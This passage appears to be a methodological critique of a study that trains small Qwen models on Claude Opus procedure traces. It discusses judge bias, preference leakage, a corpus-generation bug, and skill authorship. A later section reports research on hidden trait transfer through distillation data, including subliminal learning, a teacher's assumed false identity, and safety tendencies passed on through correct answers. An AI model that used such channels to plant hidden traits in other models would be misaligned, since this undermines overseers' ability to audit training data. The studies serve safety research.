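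A match between the traces and the test tasks is more troublesome because it has no effect until training. The students were trained on Opus's solutions to Opus's tasks, then tested on other tasks from the same batch, covering the same 40 skills. Some of this familiarity helps equally under both prompts, so it cancels out of the lift. But every training prompt included a procedure, so the test prompt with a procedure looks more like the training data than the one without. Any extra help from this resemblance adds to the lift in full.

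| Corpus bias | In the procedure effect | In the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks too easy for everyone | Cancels, except near the ceiling | Cancels, except near the ceiling |
| Tasks built around the procedure | Stays | Cancels only if it helps equally before and after training |
| Traces that resemble the test | Stays, after training, if it helps more with the procedure | Stays to the same extent |

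Strozzi proposes a judge from a third family or human raters as a further check. Either would produce another value of Δ(Opus, Opus, Opus; J), which would help in assessing the judge error, especially with human raters, who may not share the models' mistakes. But in World B human raters would pass the same 12 answers, because the answers are right. Learning about the corpus error requires changing P, T or S, which means writing new material and running the students again.

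People can also read the material itself, which is a different task from grading answers to it. A case from July 2026 shows how much reading the material can matter.

### A false result that survived replication

Serkan Ballı's *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes an error in the author's own experiment. Ballı wanted to measure the biases of model judges in Turkish and English. Each item paired a factual answer with a false one, and the judge had to say which was more faithful to a passage. The English pairs came from an existing benchmark, while DeepSeek wrote both answers in each Turkish pair from Wikipedia passages. The three judges were DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM, each from a different model family.

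One measure was whether a judge chose the same answer when the labels changed from A and B to 1 and 2. GLM scored 0.96 on the English pairs and about 0.64 on the Turkish ones, so it appeared to handle Turkish poorly.

Ballı tested this in the usual ways. The low score first appeared with 50 items and remained with 500 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.68). Gemini scored 0.99 and DeepSeek 0.85 on the same Turkish pairs, and this order matched how well each model did on separate measurements of its Turkish.

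GLM split Turkish words into fewer pieces than the other judges did, so tokenization does not explain the result. Technical reports from GLM's developer suggested that the model had seen relatively little Turkish in training. DeepSeek's false answers were also very short, averaging about two words, compared with about 45 for Gemini's. Ballı inferred that such short answers gave a judge little information, which would most affect the judge with the weakest Turkish.

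Finally, Ballı had Gemini write the Turkish pairs instead. GLM scored 1.00 on Gemini's pairs and 0.61 on a matching set of 200 DeepSeek pairs. This seemed to confirm that something about DeepSeek's writing was particularly difficult for GLM, and Ballı made it the central finding of the paper.

Then Ballı read about twenty of the raw items and found them worthless. The software applied the same five-token limit to writing answers as to judging them (a token is a word or part of a word). Five tokens are enough for a judge that only replies "A" or "B", but the limit cut DeepSeek's answers off almost immediately. Gemini's answers went through different code with no such limit. The DeepSeek set contained no proper false answers. Of the items meant to be false answers, 81.0% were the start of a polite opening such as "Of course", 12.2% were exact copies of the factual answer, and 6.8% were other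 fragments.

Ballı raised the limit to 300 tokens and told the model to leave out introductory phrases. The share of valid items rose from 0% to 98.8%, and GLM's score on DeepSeek's pairs rose from 0.61 to 1.00, which showed that there had never been a language gap.

A second result changed but did not disappear. Ballı had also tested whether judges prefer an answer with a bullet point in front of it. As a judge, DeepSeek chose the bulleted version 43% of the time when the Turkish answer was one or two words long, and 81% when it was 16 words or longer. The preference was real, but the fault had reversed it by shortening the answers.

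Using judges from three families did not expose any of this. The judges disagreed sharply, and Ballı attributed this to differences in their ability. Combining their verdicts by majority vote would have hidden the fault, since the vote still picked the factual answer on 96.2% of the broken items. Strozzi's judges agreed closely, but neither agreement nor disagreement among judges shows whether the items are sound.

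Ballı counts changing the author among the checks that failed, which seems a little harsh. It was the only one of those checks that altered the corpus, and it correctly showed that the result depended on who had written the items. The mistake was to explain that dependence before looking at what the two authors had written.

### Checking the items themselves

Ballı explains the failure with an idea from software engineering. A test oracle is any procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct. Often the only way to check the output is to do the work again, so programmers look for a relation that the output should satisfy and test that instead.

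Some ways of writing false answers fix how the false answer relates to the true one. If a script makes a false answer by changing a number in a true sentence, the two sentences must differ, and a computer can compare them instantly. If a model makes up the false answer freely, there is no rule to check it against, so somebody has to read it.

To demonstrate this, Ballı took 50 Turkish sentences containing numbers and used a script to change the first number in each. The script was designed to skip some sentences at random, and it skipped 20, leaving the "false" version identical to the true one. Comparing the two strings in each pair correctly sorted all 50 into changed and unchanged, with no model calls or human reading.

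The demonstration is a rather easy test of string comparison, because the planted fault was exactly the kind that string comparison detects. It would also have found the 12.2% of DeepSeek's answers that were exact copies, and a word count would have raised suspicion about the rest. So some automatic checks are useful even on a corpus that a model has written freely, but there is no automatic way to confirm that an item in it is good.

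For that, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items for every combination of generator, language and prompt before calculating any results. The number comes from a standard formula. To have probability C of seeing at least one faulty item when a share p of the items are faulty, one must read

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 99% confidence, this gives 13 items if 30% are faulty, 21 if 20% are, and 44 if 10% are. Ballı also recommends that researchers report the average length of the generated text and the share of copies and fragments. If that share is 10% or more, they should repair the items or leave them out. Ballı acknowledges that these thresholds come from a single case, and other tasks will need their own.

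Reading a handful of items has helped in other studies too. In Xin's training set, a classifier that looked only at surface features did worse than chance on the programming questions, which was hard to explain. Xin read ten of them and found that in each one the wrong option was a copy of the right one with a single symbol changed. Strozzi discovered through spot checks why the untrained 4B model had scored 0 out of 200.

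### A fault and a preference

Ballı's case involved a software fault, whereas the worry about Opus is that it has preferences, such as a habit of writing tasks that suit its own procedures. These preferences would leave every item complete and well written. The size of the false gap in Ballı's case is therefore no guide to how large a bias in Strozzi's corpus might be. But in both cases, larger samples, more judges and a plausible mechanism all come after the corpus, so they can make a result look firmer without testing the material it rests on.

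The reading protocol works less well for corpus errors. A corpus error of 0.060 would correspond to about 12 of the 200 tasks, or 6%. A random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 71% of the time, but the reader would also have to recognise it, and a task with a trap in the right place looks like a good task. Reading each task next to its procedure would help the reader check whether the difficulty repeats one of the steps, or even its wording. There are five test tasks for each of the 40 procedures, so one person could read the whole test in a few days. This would identify the suspicious tasks, but not how many passes they had added.

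## Procedures rewritten by a model

In Strozzi's study, Opus turned each skill's short description into numbered steps and also wrote tasks for the skill. Both jobs required assumptions about what makes the skill hard and where people go wrong. The same mistake can therefore prompt a warning in the procedure and a trap in the tasks. Even if Opus wrote the tasks without seeing the finished procedure, the two texts would probably cover many of the same mistakes.

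The procedure effect then depends partly on how useful the method is and partly on how well it matches the difficulties in the test. A teacher who writes both the textbook and the exam creates the same problem.

### One fallacy, two tasks

The following example is invented. A false dilemma is an argument that treats two options as the only ones when there are others. Suppose the procedure for spotting one reads:

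1. Find the two options that the argument presents.
2. Check whether they cover every case. If they do, the "either/or" is not a fallacy.
3. If there is a third option, answer yes. Otherwise answer no.

Step 2 warns against treating every "either/or" as a fallacy. The first task tests for this mistake: "Either the alarm went off last night or it didn't. If it didn't, the sensor needs checking." This is not a false dilemma, but a student that reacts to the wording will say it is, and Step 2 corrects that error.

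The second task tests the same fallacy: "Anyone who cares about this town will vote for the bridge. Mara is voting against it, so she doesn't care about the town." This is a false dilemma, since Mara may care about the town and still think the bridge is a waste of money. But the argument contains no "either/or", so a student that follows step 1 literally may find no pair of options and answer "no", although it might have answered correctly without the procedure.

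Suppose a student passes 40% of tasks like the first without the procedure and 80% with it. On tasks like the second, it passes 60% without and 55% with. If a share m of the test resembles the first task, the procedure effect is

Δ = 0.40m − 0.05(1 − m)

The effect is +0.40 if every task is of the first kind, +0.175 if half are, and −0.05 if none are. The student and the procedure are the same in all three cases, and the effect can vary this much even with perfect grading.

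The lift can also depend on m. If training adds 0.10 to the procedure effect on tasks that the procedure anticipates and nothing on the others, the lift is 0.10m, which is 0.07 on a test where m is 0.7 and 0.02 where m is 0.2. Strozzi's data give no estimate of m, and we don't know what it would be in ordinary use either.

### The student still has to follow the steps

Strozzi replies that the test is not a tautology, because the student must still carry out the procedure correctly. This seems right, since the warning in step 2 leaves the student to decide whether the argument about the alarm is a fallacy. The results also support the reply. The untrained 0.8B and 4B models passed fewer tasks with the procedures than without them, which would be hard to explain if the procedures revealed the answers.

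The reply shows that a good fit doesn't guarantee a gain, but it doesn't show how much of a gain comes from the fit. Strozzi's claim covers only tasks aligned with the procedure, and the test doesn't cover choosing the right procedure or combining several.

Fit may matter more for some skills than for others. Under the original scoring, the procedure helped the trained 4B student on 11 of the 40 skills, most of which involve interpretation or spatial and social reasoning. Readers can reasonably disagree about what a metaphor means. A procedure that conveys how Opus interprets text could help a student match Opus's answer, even if another careful reader would prefer a different one. This is speculation, but it is a reason to check those 11 skills first.

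*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) built tasks from procedures on a larger scale, using a pipeline to generate 1,000 tasks from the text of about 500 publicly available skills. It scored models both on following instructions and on achieving the goal. Access to the relevant skill raised results by 5 to 22 points, "driven largely by instruction following". A model that hasn't seen the instructions can follow them only by luck, so part of such a gain is almost automatic.

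*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of fit. The team built a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks for six professional roles. In one experiment, they used records of attempts at a single role's tasks to revise the instructions for handling PDF files. The revision based on project managers' tasks raised scores on those tasks by 11.7 points, and the one based on data scientists' tasks raised scores on theirs by 6.2 points. When the team swapped the two revised texts, scores fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Both texts were nominally about the same skill, but project managers needed summaries from their PDFs and data scientists needed data. Revising a text after seeing attempts at the tasks probably produces a closer fit than Opus's arrangement did, so these figures don't carry over to Strozzi's test.

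### How much the author matters when a script does the scoring

Several recent benchmarks for AI agents check results with a script, so a model judge's bias cannot explain differences between procedures. In this literature, a "skill" is usually the written text itself, sometimes with code or reference files attached, so it corresponds to what Strozzi calls a procedure.

The best-known comparison is by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, whose format Strozzi's procedures follow. People wrote the task instructions, and scripts checked the agents' work. Each agent attempted the tasks with no skill and with a curated one. Five of the seven agents also had a third condition, in which the agent wrote down its own guidance before starting. Their pass rates, in percent, were:

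| Model | No skill | Curated skill | Self-generated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.0 | 45.3 | 21.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.6 | 44.7 | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6 | 44.5 | 32.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3 | 31.8 | 15.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 27.7 | 11.0 |
| Average | 22.3 | 38.8 | 21.0 |

The paper's two headline figures, both from its first version (February 2026), cover different sets of agents. Curated skills added 16.2 points on average across all seven agents, while self-generated skills lowered results by an average of 1.3 points across these five. On the same five, curated skills added 16.5 points, which puts them nearly 18 points ahead of self-generated skills. Most of the loss from self-generated skills is due to GPT-5.2. Without it, the average loss is about 0.3 points.

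A later version of the paper covers 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and agent software, and reports a gain of 16.6 points from curated skills. It keeps the self-generated condition only as a diagnostic on three combinations, where one session writes the skill and a fresh session uses it. Li and colleagues report that the model-written skills still don't reproduce the curated gain, but caution that the shortfall also depends on whether the second session finds the skill and on interference between the two sessions.

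Some of the 18 points probably also comes from a close fit between the skills and the tasks. Contributors supplied both the tasks and the curated skills, and the later version's rules reject tasks that the skills do not make much easier. Li and colleagues banned task-specific answers from the skills and checked for leaks. But among the ten tasks with the largest gains, they repeatedly found skills that explained file-format requirements the checking script would enforce. People can therefore also produce a close fit by how they select tasks.

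Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, repeated the comparison in October 2026 on 83 SkillsBench tasks, using GPT-6 Luna throughout:

| Skill given to the agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-generated | 42.9% |
| Human-curated | 56.4% |
| Optimised by the model | 60.7% |

GPT-6 Luna wrote both the self-generated and the optimised skills, yet their results differ by 17.8 points. For the optimised skills, an agent ran each draft on tasks, studied why it failed and revised it, trying up to four candidates per skill, and a separate reviewer checked the changes. The writing process can evidently matter as much as which model does the writing. Strozzi describes no such loop for Opus's rewriting, so Opus's procedures may have more in common with the self-generated skills, although Opus started from a curated description.

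This feedback also fits the text to the tasks, so the 60.7% doesn't show that the model has more knowledge of the work than the human curators. The advantage also varied by category. The optimised skills scored 52 points higher than the curated ones in mathematics but 17 points lower in cybersecurity, though those categories contain only five and seven tasks.

### Generated texts that beat handcrafted ones

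Belikova and colleagues found the opposite of the SkillsBench result. For each of 22 skills, they prepared a handcrafted text, adapted from public sources, and one drafted by a language model. Thirteen models then attempted the tasks, with one call per attempt, and automated tests checked the output. On average across the models, 34.1% of attempts passed every test without a skill, 34.1% with the handcrafted text and 36.8% with the generated one. The generated text did better than the handcrafted one for 12 of the 13 models. Counting partial successes reduces its average advantage from 2.6 points to about 1.

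The generated texts were also broader. The handcrafted text for SQL, a language for querying databases, explains how to turn one unfamiliar database into a structured file. The generated text covers many kinds of query, ways to speed them up and several software libraries. The broader text is more likely to match a varied set of tasks, whoever wrote it. Shared authorship may also have helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted 288 of the 382 tasks and may have written the generated texts, but the paper describes their author only as a frontier model. Comparing the handcrafted and generated texts on just the 56 tasks adapted from existing benchmarks would help separate the effect of breadth from that of shared authorship.

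The same team had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, revise the handcrafted texts once. Pass rates for three Qwen3.5 models rose by 3.7, 6.7 and 3.8 points, similar to Strozzi's gains. The revision changed only the instructions, and the models received no training.

These comparisons are mostly between people and models, or between writing methods. In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the model that wrote the skills, while a separate model, MiniMax-2.5, carried out all the tasks. Scripts did most of the scoring. Under the writing method whose results varied most, the pass rate was 10.2% with skills by Kimi K2.5 and 20.3% with skills by GPT-5, each with a margin of about 5 points either way. These were the lowest and highest rates among the six models that wrote skills, so 10 points is a high estimate of the effect of changing the writing model.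 Under the method whose results varied least, the range was 5 or 6 points.

MiniMax-2.5 solved about 17% of the tasks without a skill, and just over half of the 30 combinations of skill author and method did worse. Zhou and colleagues attribute such losses to incomplete steps and wrong assumptions in the skills, which interfere with what the model already knows. They kept only tasks that a reference skill made solvable, so a good skill would have helped.

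Sometimes it makes little difference who writes a skill. In *SkillEvolBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6's results with curated and self-generated skills were within 3.4 points of each other on each of six success rates. A model can also benefit from skills that come from another model family. In *SkillCommit* (2026), such skills improved the decisions of Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the same family as Strozzi's students.

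### Consequences for the lifts

Changing the procedure's author, or how the author works, has shifted pass rates by anywhere from almost nothing to 18 points. Strozzi's lifts are between 4 and 7.5 points, so authorship could have a larger effect than the one the study was designed to measure. Re-judging would not reveal the effect of authorship.

This doesn't show that Opus's authorship changed the lifts. Most of the agent tasks need specialised knowledge that a procedure can supply, whereas Strozzi's tasks are short reasoning questions that the students often answer correctly without help. The effect of a different author could also cancel out when the lift is calculated, and none of these studies measured a lift under two authors.

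The direction of any bias is also uncertain. The measured effect of the procedures would be too large if they fit the tasks closely, and too small if they were poor, as the self-generated skills in SkillsBench suggest. Better procedures might have helped more than Strozzi reports.

Poor procedures could have the opposite effect on the lift. If Opus's steps were awkward for small models, the untrained students would struggle to follow them, and training on Opus's solutions could teach them how. The procedure effect would then start low and recover, producing a larger lift than clear procedures would have. The 0.8B and 4B models, which did worse with the procedures before training, also had the larger lifts. Strozzi takes this to mean that training helps most where a model struggles with procedures in general, but the models may have struggled only with the way Opus wrote these.

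## Training traces that carry the generator's habits to the student

Fine-tuning teaches a student to predict each word of a trace, so the student picks up the generator's phrasing, layout and order of argument along with its method. If the generator or a related model later grades the student, it may reward those habits even when they don't improve the answer, a bias called preference leakage. This differs from self-preference because the judge is grading another model's writing, and that model may come from a different family.

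Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Preference Leakage*. By their definition, it occurs when a judge gives the student a higher score than an unrelated judge of similar ability would, because the judge is related to the generator. They distinguish three relationships: the generator and judge can be the same model, as in Strozzi's study; one can inherit from the other, through fine-tuning or training on its output; or they can belong to the same family.

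### Measuring the leakage

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from a public collection. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B separately on each teacher's answers, starting from versions with no instruction training so that the students would not already have another model's habits. They then compared students that had the same base model but different teachers on two sets of mostly open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. The teachers served as judges and picked the better of two answers.

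The preference leakage score starts from how much better a student does under its own teacher than on average under the two teachers:

student's term = (win rate under its own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

The score is the mean of the two students' terms. For example, a student that wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other averages 50%, so its term is (60 − 50) / 50 = +20%. If there are no ties, its rival also wins 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other, so the score for the pair is also +20%.

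In one real case, the Mistral student trained on GPT-4o's data won 55.1% of comparisons against Gemini's student when GPT-4o was the judge, and 36.8% when Gemini was. Each student therefore won when its own teacher judged. The score is the average of two terms, 19.9% for GPT-4o's student and 16.9% for Gemini's, which is 18.4%. When win rates are near 50%, the score roughly equals the change in win rate, in percentage points, from switching judges.

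Averaged over the two benchmarks, the scores were:

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

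The score measures disagreement between two judges, so a value near zero doesn't show that either is unbiased. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences. A high value doesn't show which judge is biased. To find out, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions. Measured against their judgments, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. The table is consistent with this, since the three pairs that include Gemini have the highest scores for both base models.

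The exact figures depend on the judges' instructions. Rewording the judging prompts raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7% and slightly lowered the AlpacaEval score.

### What makes it larger or smaller

The team ran its follow-up tests on Mistral students with GPT-4o and Gemini, where the starting score was 23.6%:

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model generates and judges | 23.6% |
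| Generator had trained on the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Generator had trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Judge from the generator's family, close version | 8.9% |
| Judge from the generator's family, older series | 2.8% |
| Student learns from the teacher's choices between answers | 5.2% |
| Student only sees four of the teacher's answers in its prompt | −2.7% |

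In the inheritance tests, a Mistral model trained on the judge's outputs wrote the training data for a new Mistral student. Almost all of the leakage remained after this extra step, so a researcher would need to know where the generator's own training data came from as well as which company made the generator.

Within a family, the leakage was much smaller. The close versions were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the older ones were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Part of the drop may be due to weaker judging. A weaker judge that often picks at random pulls every win rate towards 50%, which lowers the score whether or not the judge is biased.

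The training method also mattered a good deal. Leakage was highest with supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's own words, which is the method Strozzi uses. In direct preference optimisation, the student writes two answers and learns from the teacher's choice between them, so it never copies the teacher's text. The students trained this way had first trained on answers written by people.

Diluting the teacher's data reduces the bias only gradually. Li and colleagues replaced part of the training set with answers from people or other models, keeping the total at 30,000 examples. The bias score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no share below which the bias disappeared.

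Small students tended to show more leakage than large ones. Among Qwen3 students, the leakage score was 31.8% at 0.6 billion parameters, 30.2% at 1.7 billion and 24.1% at 4 billion. The team guesses that a small model mostly learns whatever recurs most often, such as formatting. Strozzi's students are about this size and come from a later Qwen series.

### Judges reward habits they don't recognise

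A judge's bias towards its own students does not seem to depend on recognising them. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, where guessing would give about 50%. BERT, a much smaller language model that they trained as a classifier, correctly named which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, where guessing would give about 33%. The students' answers clearly carry a signature that the judges fail to recognise, so asking a judge whether it recognises its student is not a valid test for leakage.

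Some of the teacher's signature is grammatical. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found that students reproduce their teacher's typical sequences of parts of speech, even after formatting markers left over from training are removed.

To see which habits the judges were rewarding, Li and colleagues had Qwen3 8B rewrite the answers before judging, each time neutralising one kind of feature:

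| Version judged | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style neutralised | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Format neutralised | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Wording neutralised | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Style and format account for up to half of the leakage in one pair and less than a quarter in the other. The team did not remove all three features at once, so the rest could come from other surface habits or from a real difference in what the answers contain. A rewriting model also adds its own habits.

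Another experiment tried to correct the judge. Using comparisons that people had labelled, the team measured "error bias", the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly preferred the favoured side minus the rate at which it wrongly preferred the other. It started at 17.8 and was little changed by instructing GPT-4 to be impartial (18.3) or by paraphrasing (18.7). The paraphrasing result is hard to reconcile with the earlier test, in which rewriting helped. Estimating the bias on a held-out set of similar comparisons and then adjusting for it worked best, reducing error bias to 7.3.

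This result is less certain than the others because the paper describes the data in two ways. In the main text, one answer in each pair comes from a student of GPT-4. In the appendix, GPT-4 wrote the other answer. If the appendix is right, the figure would reflect self-preference, not leakage.

### Little sign of leakage in Strozzi's verdicts

The closest match to Strozzi's study in these data is the 11.7% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Qwen students. A shift of that size would be much larger than the lifts. But those judges chose the better of two open-ended answers, whereas Opus decided whether a single answer passed, usually on a question with a definite answer. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on such questions, such as those in mathematics (they write the reverse in one sentence, apparently by mistake).

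The regrading by GPT-5.4 allows a more direct test. If Opus favoured students trained on its traces, it should be more generous than GPT-5.4 to the trained students in particular. Adding up the three students under both prompts gives:

| Students | Passed by Opus | Passed by GPT-5.4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 903 of 1,200 | 899 of 1,200 | 4 |
| After training | 1,010 of 1,200 | 1,006 of 1,200 | 4 |

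Opus was no more generous after training than before. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals, and GPT-5.4 may share some of Opus's preferences, but leakage into the verdicts looks small here. Any leakage is most likely among the 33 free-form tasks, and the logs Strozzi released would show how the two judges differed on those.

### A filter run by the author of the traces

GPT-5.4 did not recheck the verdicts by which Opus passed 353 of its own 400 traces for training. Self-preference applies directly at this stage.

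Suppose that 60 of the 400 traces contained a mistake and that Opus caught 47 of them without rejecting any good ones. The training set would then include 13 faulty traces out of 353, or about 4%. If Opus misunderstood a skill, those traces could pass the misunderstanding on to the students. Opus may well have relied on the same misunderstanding when it wrote the test tasks and decided which answers were right. In that case, a student that had learned the mistake would gain marks for it.

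Regrading the 400 traces with another model would cost $10 to $20 at the rate Strozzi estimates for a third judge. This would show how many of the 353 traces that model would have rejected. Finding out whether those rejected traces affected the lift would require training the students again without them.

*Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses one judge to supervise training and another to evaluate the result. One model trained directly on the first judge's labels, and a simpler model trained on that model's output. Under the second judge, the simpler model scored 0.771 on a standard measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.577 for the more powerful model. The paper suggests that the more powerful model had learned the first judge's quirks. In Strozzi's study, GPT-5.4's regrading partly separates the two judging roles,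 because it should not reward quirks peculiar to Opus.

Even an impartial filter removes only incorrect traces. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of the same Qwen3 model, one more willing than the other to accept a risk of harm to people. Both versions answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only answers that were correct according to official solutions or a judge from a third model family, then trained smaller models on them.

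The students then faced decisions in which a business goal conflicted with human safety. A student from IBM's Granite family chose the safer option 51.5% of the time after training on the cautious teacher's answers and 28.1% after training on the other teacher's. All the training answers were correct and none concerned safety. Filtering for correct answers therefore can't be relied on to remove a teacher's other tendencies, even when the student belongs to a different model family from the teacher.

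### Hidden traits between Claude and Qwen

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a stranger form of transfer called subliminal learning. They told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model, trained on those numbers, also came to prefer owls. If data can pass on traits that have no visible connection to its content, then reading Opus's traces would not reveal everything a student might learn from them.

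A teacher's preferences pass through unrelated text much more weakly when the student comes from a different model family. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the original experiments the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's output gives the student a similar shift. Part of the shift's effect on unrelated text is specific to the teacher, so a different model can't easily recover the preference from that text.

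A generator's preference can pass to a student from a different model family, though the effect is weaker. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model that favoured cats. The Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none out of 1,000 before training.

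Large amounts of data can strengthen the effect. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, told a Qwen teacher that it was a different model and trained a Gemma student on its output after removing every mention of the assumed name. When the assumed identity was GPT, the student ranked "GPT" first among possible identities after 100,000 examples.

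Strozzi trained the students on only 353 examples, so a purely hidden transfer from Claude to Qwen is unlikely to matter. The training did use low-rank adapters, which restrict how a model can change, and Feng and colleagues found that this restriction strengthens hidden transfer. But their experiments still used thousands of examples or more.

Ordinary prose carries a teacher's habits better than numbers do, partly because it can keep faint traces of meaning. In a published dataset meant to pass on a fondness for Catholicism without mentioning it, Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one example in 200. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found that political and social leanings passed from Llama teachers to students in other families through answers to ordinary tasks. The effect was weakest for a small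 Qwen student. In Tang and Yen's experiments, Qwen students trained on the two versions of a Mistral teacher still differed in the expected directions, but less consistently than those trained on Qwen teachers.

All of these studies gave the teacher a trait on purpose, and most of the traits would not raise a pass rate on reasoning questions. But habits like checking for exceptions, or reading a metaphor the way Opus does, could affect Strozzi's lift. Opus writes those habits out in its traces, so a Qwen student can learn them without any hidden channel.

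### Training and test tasks from one batch

After the filter, the students had just under nine traces per skill on average, and the five test tasks for each skill came from the same batch of 15 tasks. No task appears in both sets, but a model writing 15 tasks about false dilemmas may well use the same trap several times. A student could then have trained on the solution to a task nearly identical to a test task.

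When the trained 4B student took the test without a procedure, 35 of its 200 answers mentioned a "skill block", the part of the training prompt that had contained the procedure. It still passed 33 of those 35 tasks. Strozzi also gave it 52 unrelated prompts with a general system prompt (the standing instructions at the start), and the phrase never appeared. This suggests that the student had learned to use the phrase when it saw the system prompt that training and testing shared.

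The habit seems harmless, and it doesn't show that near twins inflated the lift. One could test whether they did, without more training, by finding the most similar training task for each test task and checking whether the procedure's extra passes are concentrated among the close matches. With only 13 extra passes at 4B, the check would detect only a strong pattern.

### The missing control

Strozzi's study lacks a control student trained on 353 generic Opus answers. Adding it would take one more training run for each student size, about a day in total on one graphics processor. The preprint lists three possible outcomes.

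If training on generic answers produced the same lift, the procedures in the traces would be unnecessary. The students would have learned general habits, such as reasoning in order and finishing with a clear answer, that help them use a procedure when they see one. The claim about procedural training would then fail, even though the lift was real.

If generic answers produced a smaller or negative lift, something specific to the procedural data would be responsible. Strozzi's interpretation depends on this outcome.

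The result could also vary with model size. For example, generic answers might produce all of the lift at 0.8B and none of it at 4B. No single explanation would then fit all three sizes, even though the lifts look similar.

Two of Strozzi's side experiments on the 0.8B model come close to testing this, and they gave opposite results. Both used the original, mostly script-based scoring. In one, the training set mixed traces written with and without procedures. The pass rate with a procedure in the prompt fell from 0.510 to 0.425, as if the student had learned from the added traces to ignore procedures. Strozzi treats this run as an anomalous failure.

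In the other experiment, Strozzi removed the procedures from the training prompts but kept the traces. The pass rate with a procedure rose from 0.510 to 0.570, a gain of 12 tasks, compared with 0.585 and 15 tasks for the main method. Like the previous experiment, this one can't replace the control, because the traces still followed the procedures and the run retrained whole layers of the model, which also lowered the pass rate without a procedure.

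Unlike the actual training set, generic data has neither procedures nor tasks that resemble the test. If the lift disappeared, either difference could be the reason. A closer control would have Opus solve the same 400 training tasks without procedures in its prompt.

Dubiński and colleagues used a matched control of this sort in a study of letter counting. They trained one student on a teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated prompts, after the teacher had learned to count letters. They trained a second student on an unmodified model's answers to the same prompts. The first student scored 44.1% on the counting test and the second scored 26.6%, compared with 27.3% for the untrained model. Because everything else was the same, the first student's gain must have come from what its teacher had learned.

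Comparing the control with the original student would also be less noisy than the lifts themselves. Both would start from the same untrained model, so its procedure effect cancels out:

difference in lifts = Δ of the original student − Δ of the control student

Strozzi's confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.027 at 4B and 0.043 at 2B for the difference between the original's procedure effect and the control's, assuming the two effects are about equally uncertain and their errors are independent. If the control had no lift, the expected differences would be 0.075 at 4B and 0.040 at 2B, so one run would probably be enough to detect the difference at 4B but not at 2B. The standard errors leave out variation between training runs, which Strozzi did not measure, so even the 4B comparison would need repeating with several random seeds.

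## Rebuilding the corpus with another model family

A crossed design varies the judge and the models that write the corpus separately, to show how much a result depends on each. The simplest version replaces one writing model at a time and keeps everything else the same. For example, it would compare Δ(Opus, Opus, Opus; J) with Δ(Gemini, Opus, Opus; J), where only the model that writes the procedures differs.

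Google's Gemini would be a reasonable choice to rewrite the corpus for Strozzi's study. An OpenAI model would be from the same family as GPT-5.4, the second judge, and another Qwen model would be from the same family as the students. Neither judge is from Gemini's family, but Opus would still grade answers to tasks it wrote in any version of the study that keeps those tasks.

### Three replacements, cheapest first

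New procedures cost least. Gemini would write 40 of them from Strozzi's original short descriptions, without seeing Opus's versions. The three students, before and after training, would then answer the existing 200 tasks with the new procedures in the prompt, which makes 1,200 fresh answers. Their answers without a procedure stay as they are, so that pass rate drops out of the comparison:

Δ(Opus, Opus, Opus; J) − Δ(Gemini, Opus, Opus; J) = pass rate with Opus's procedures − pass rate with Gemini's procedures

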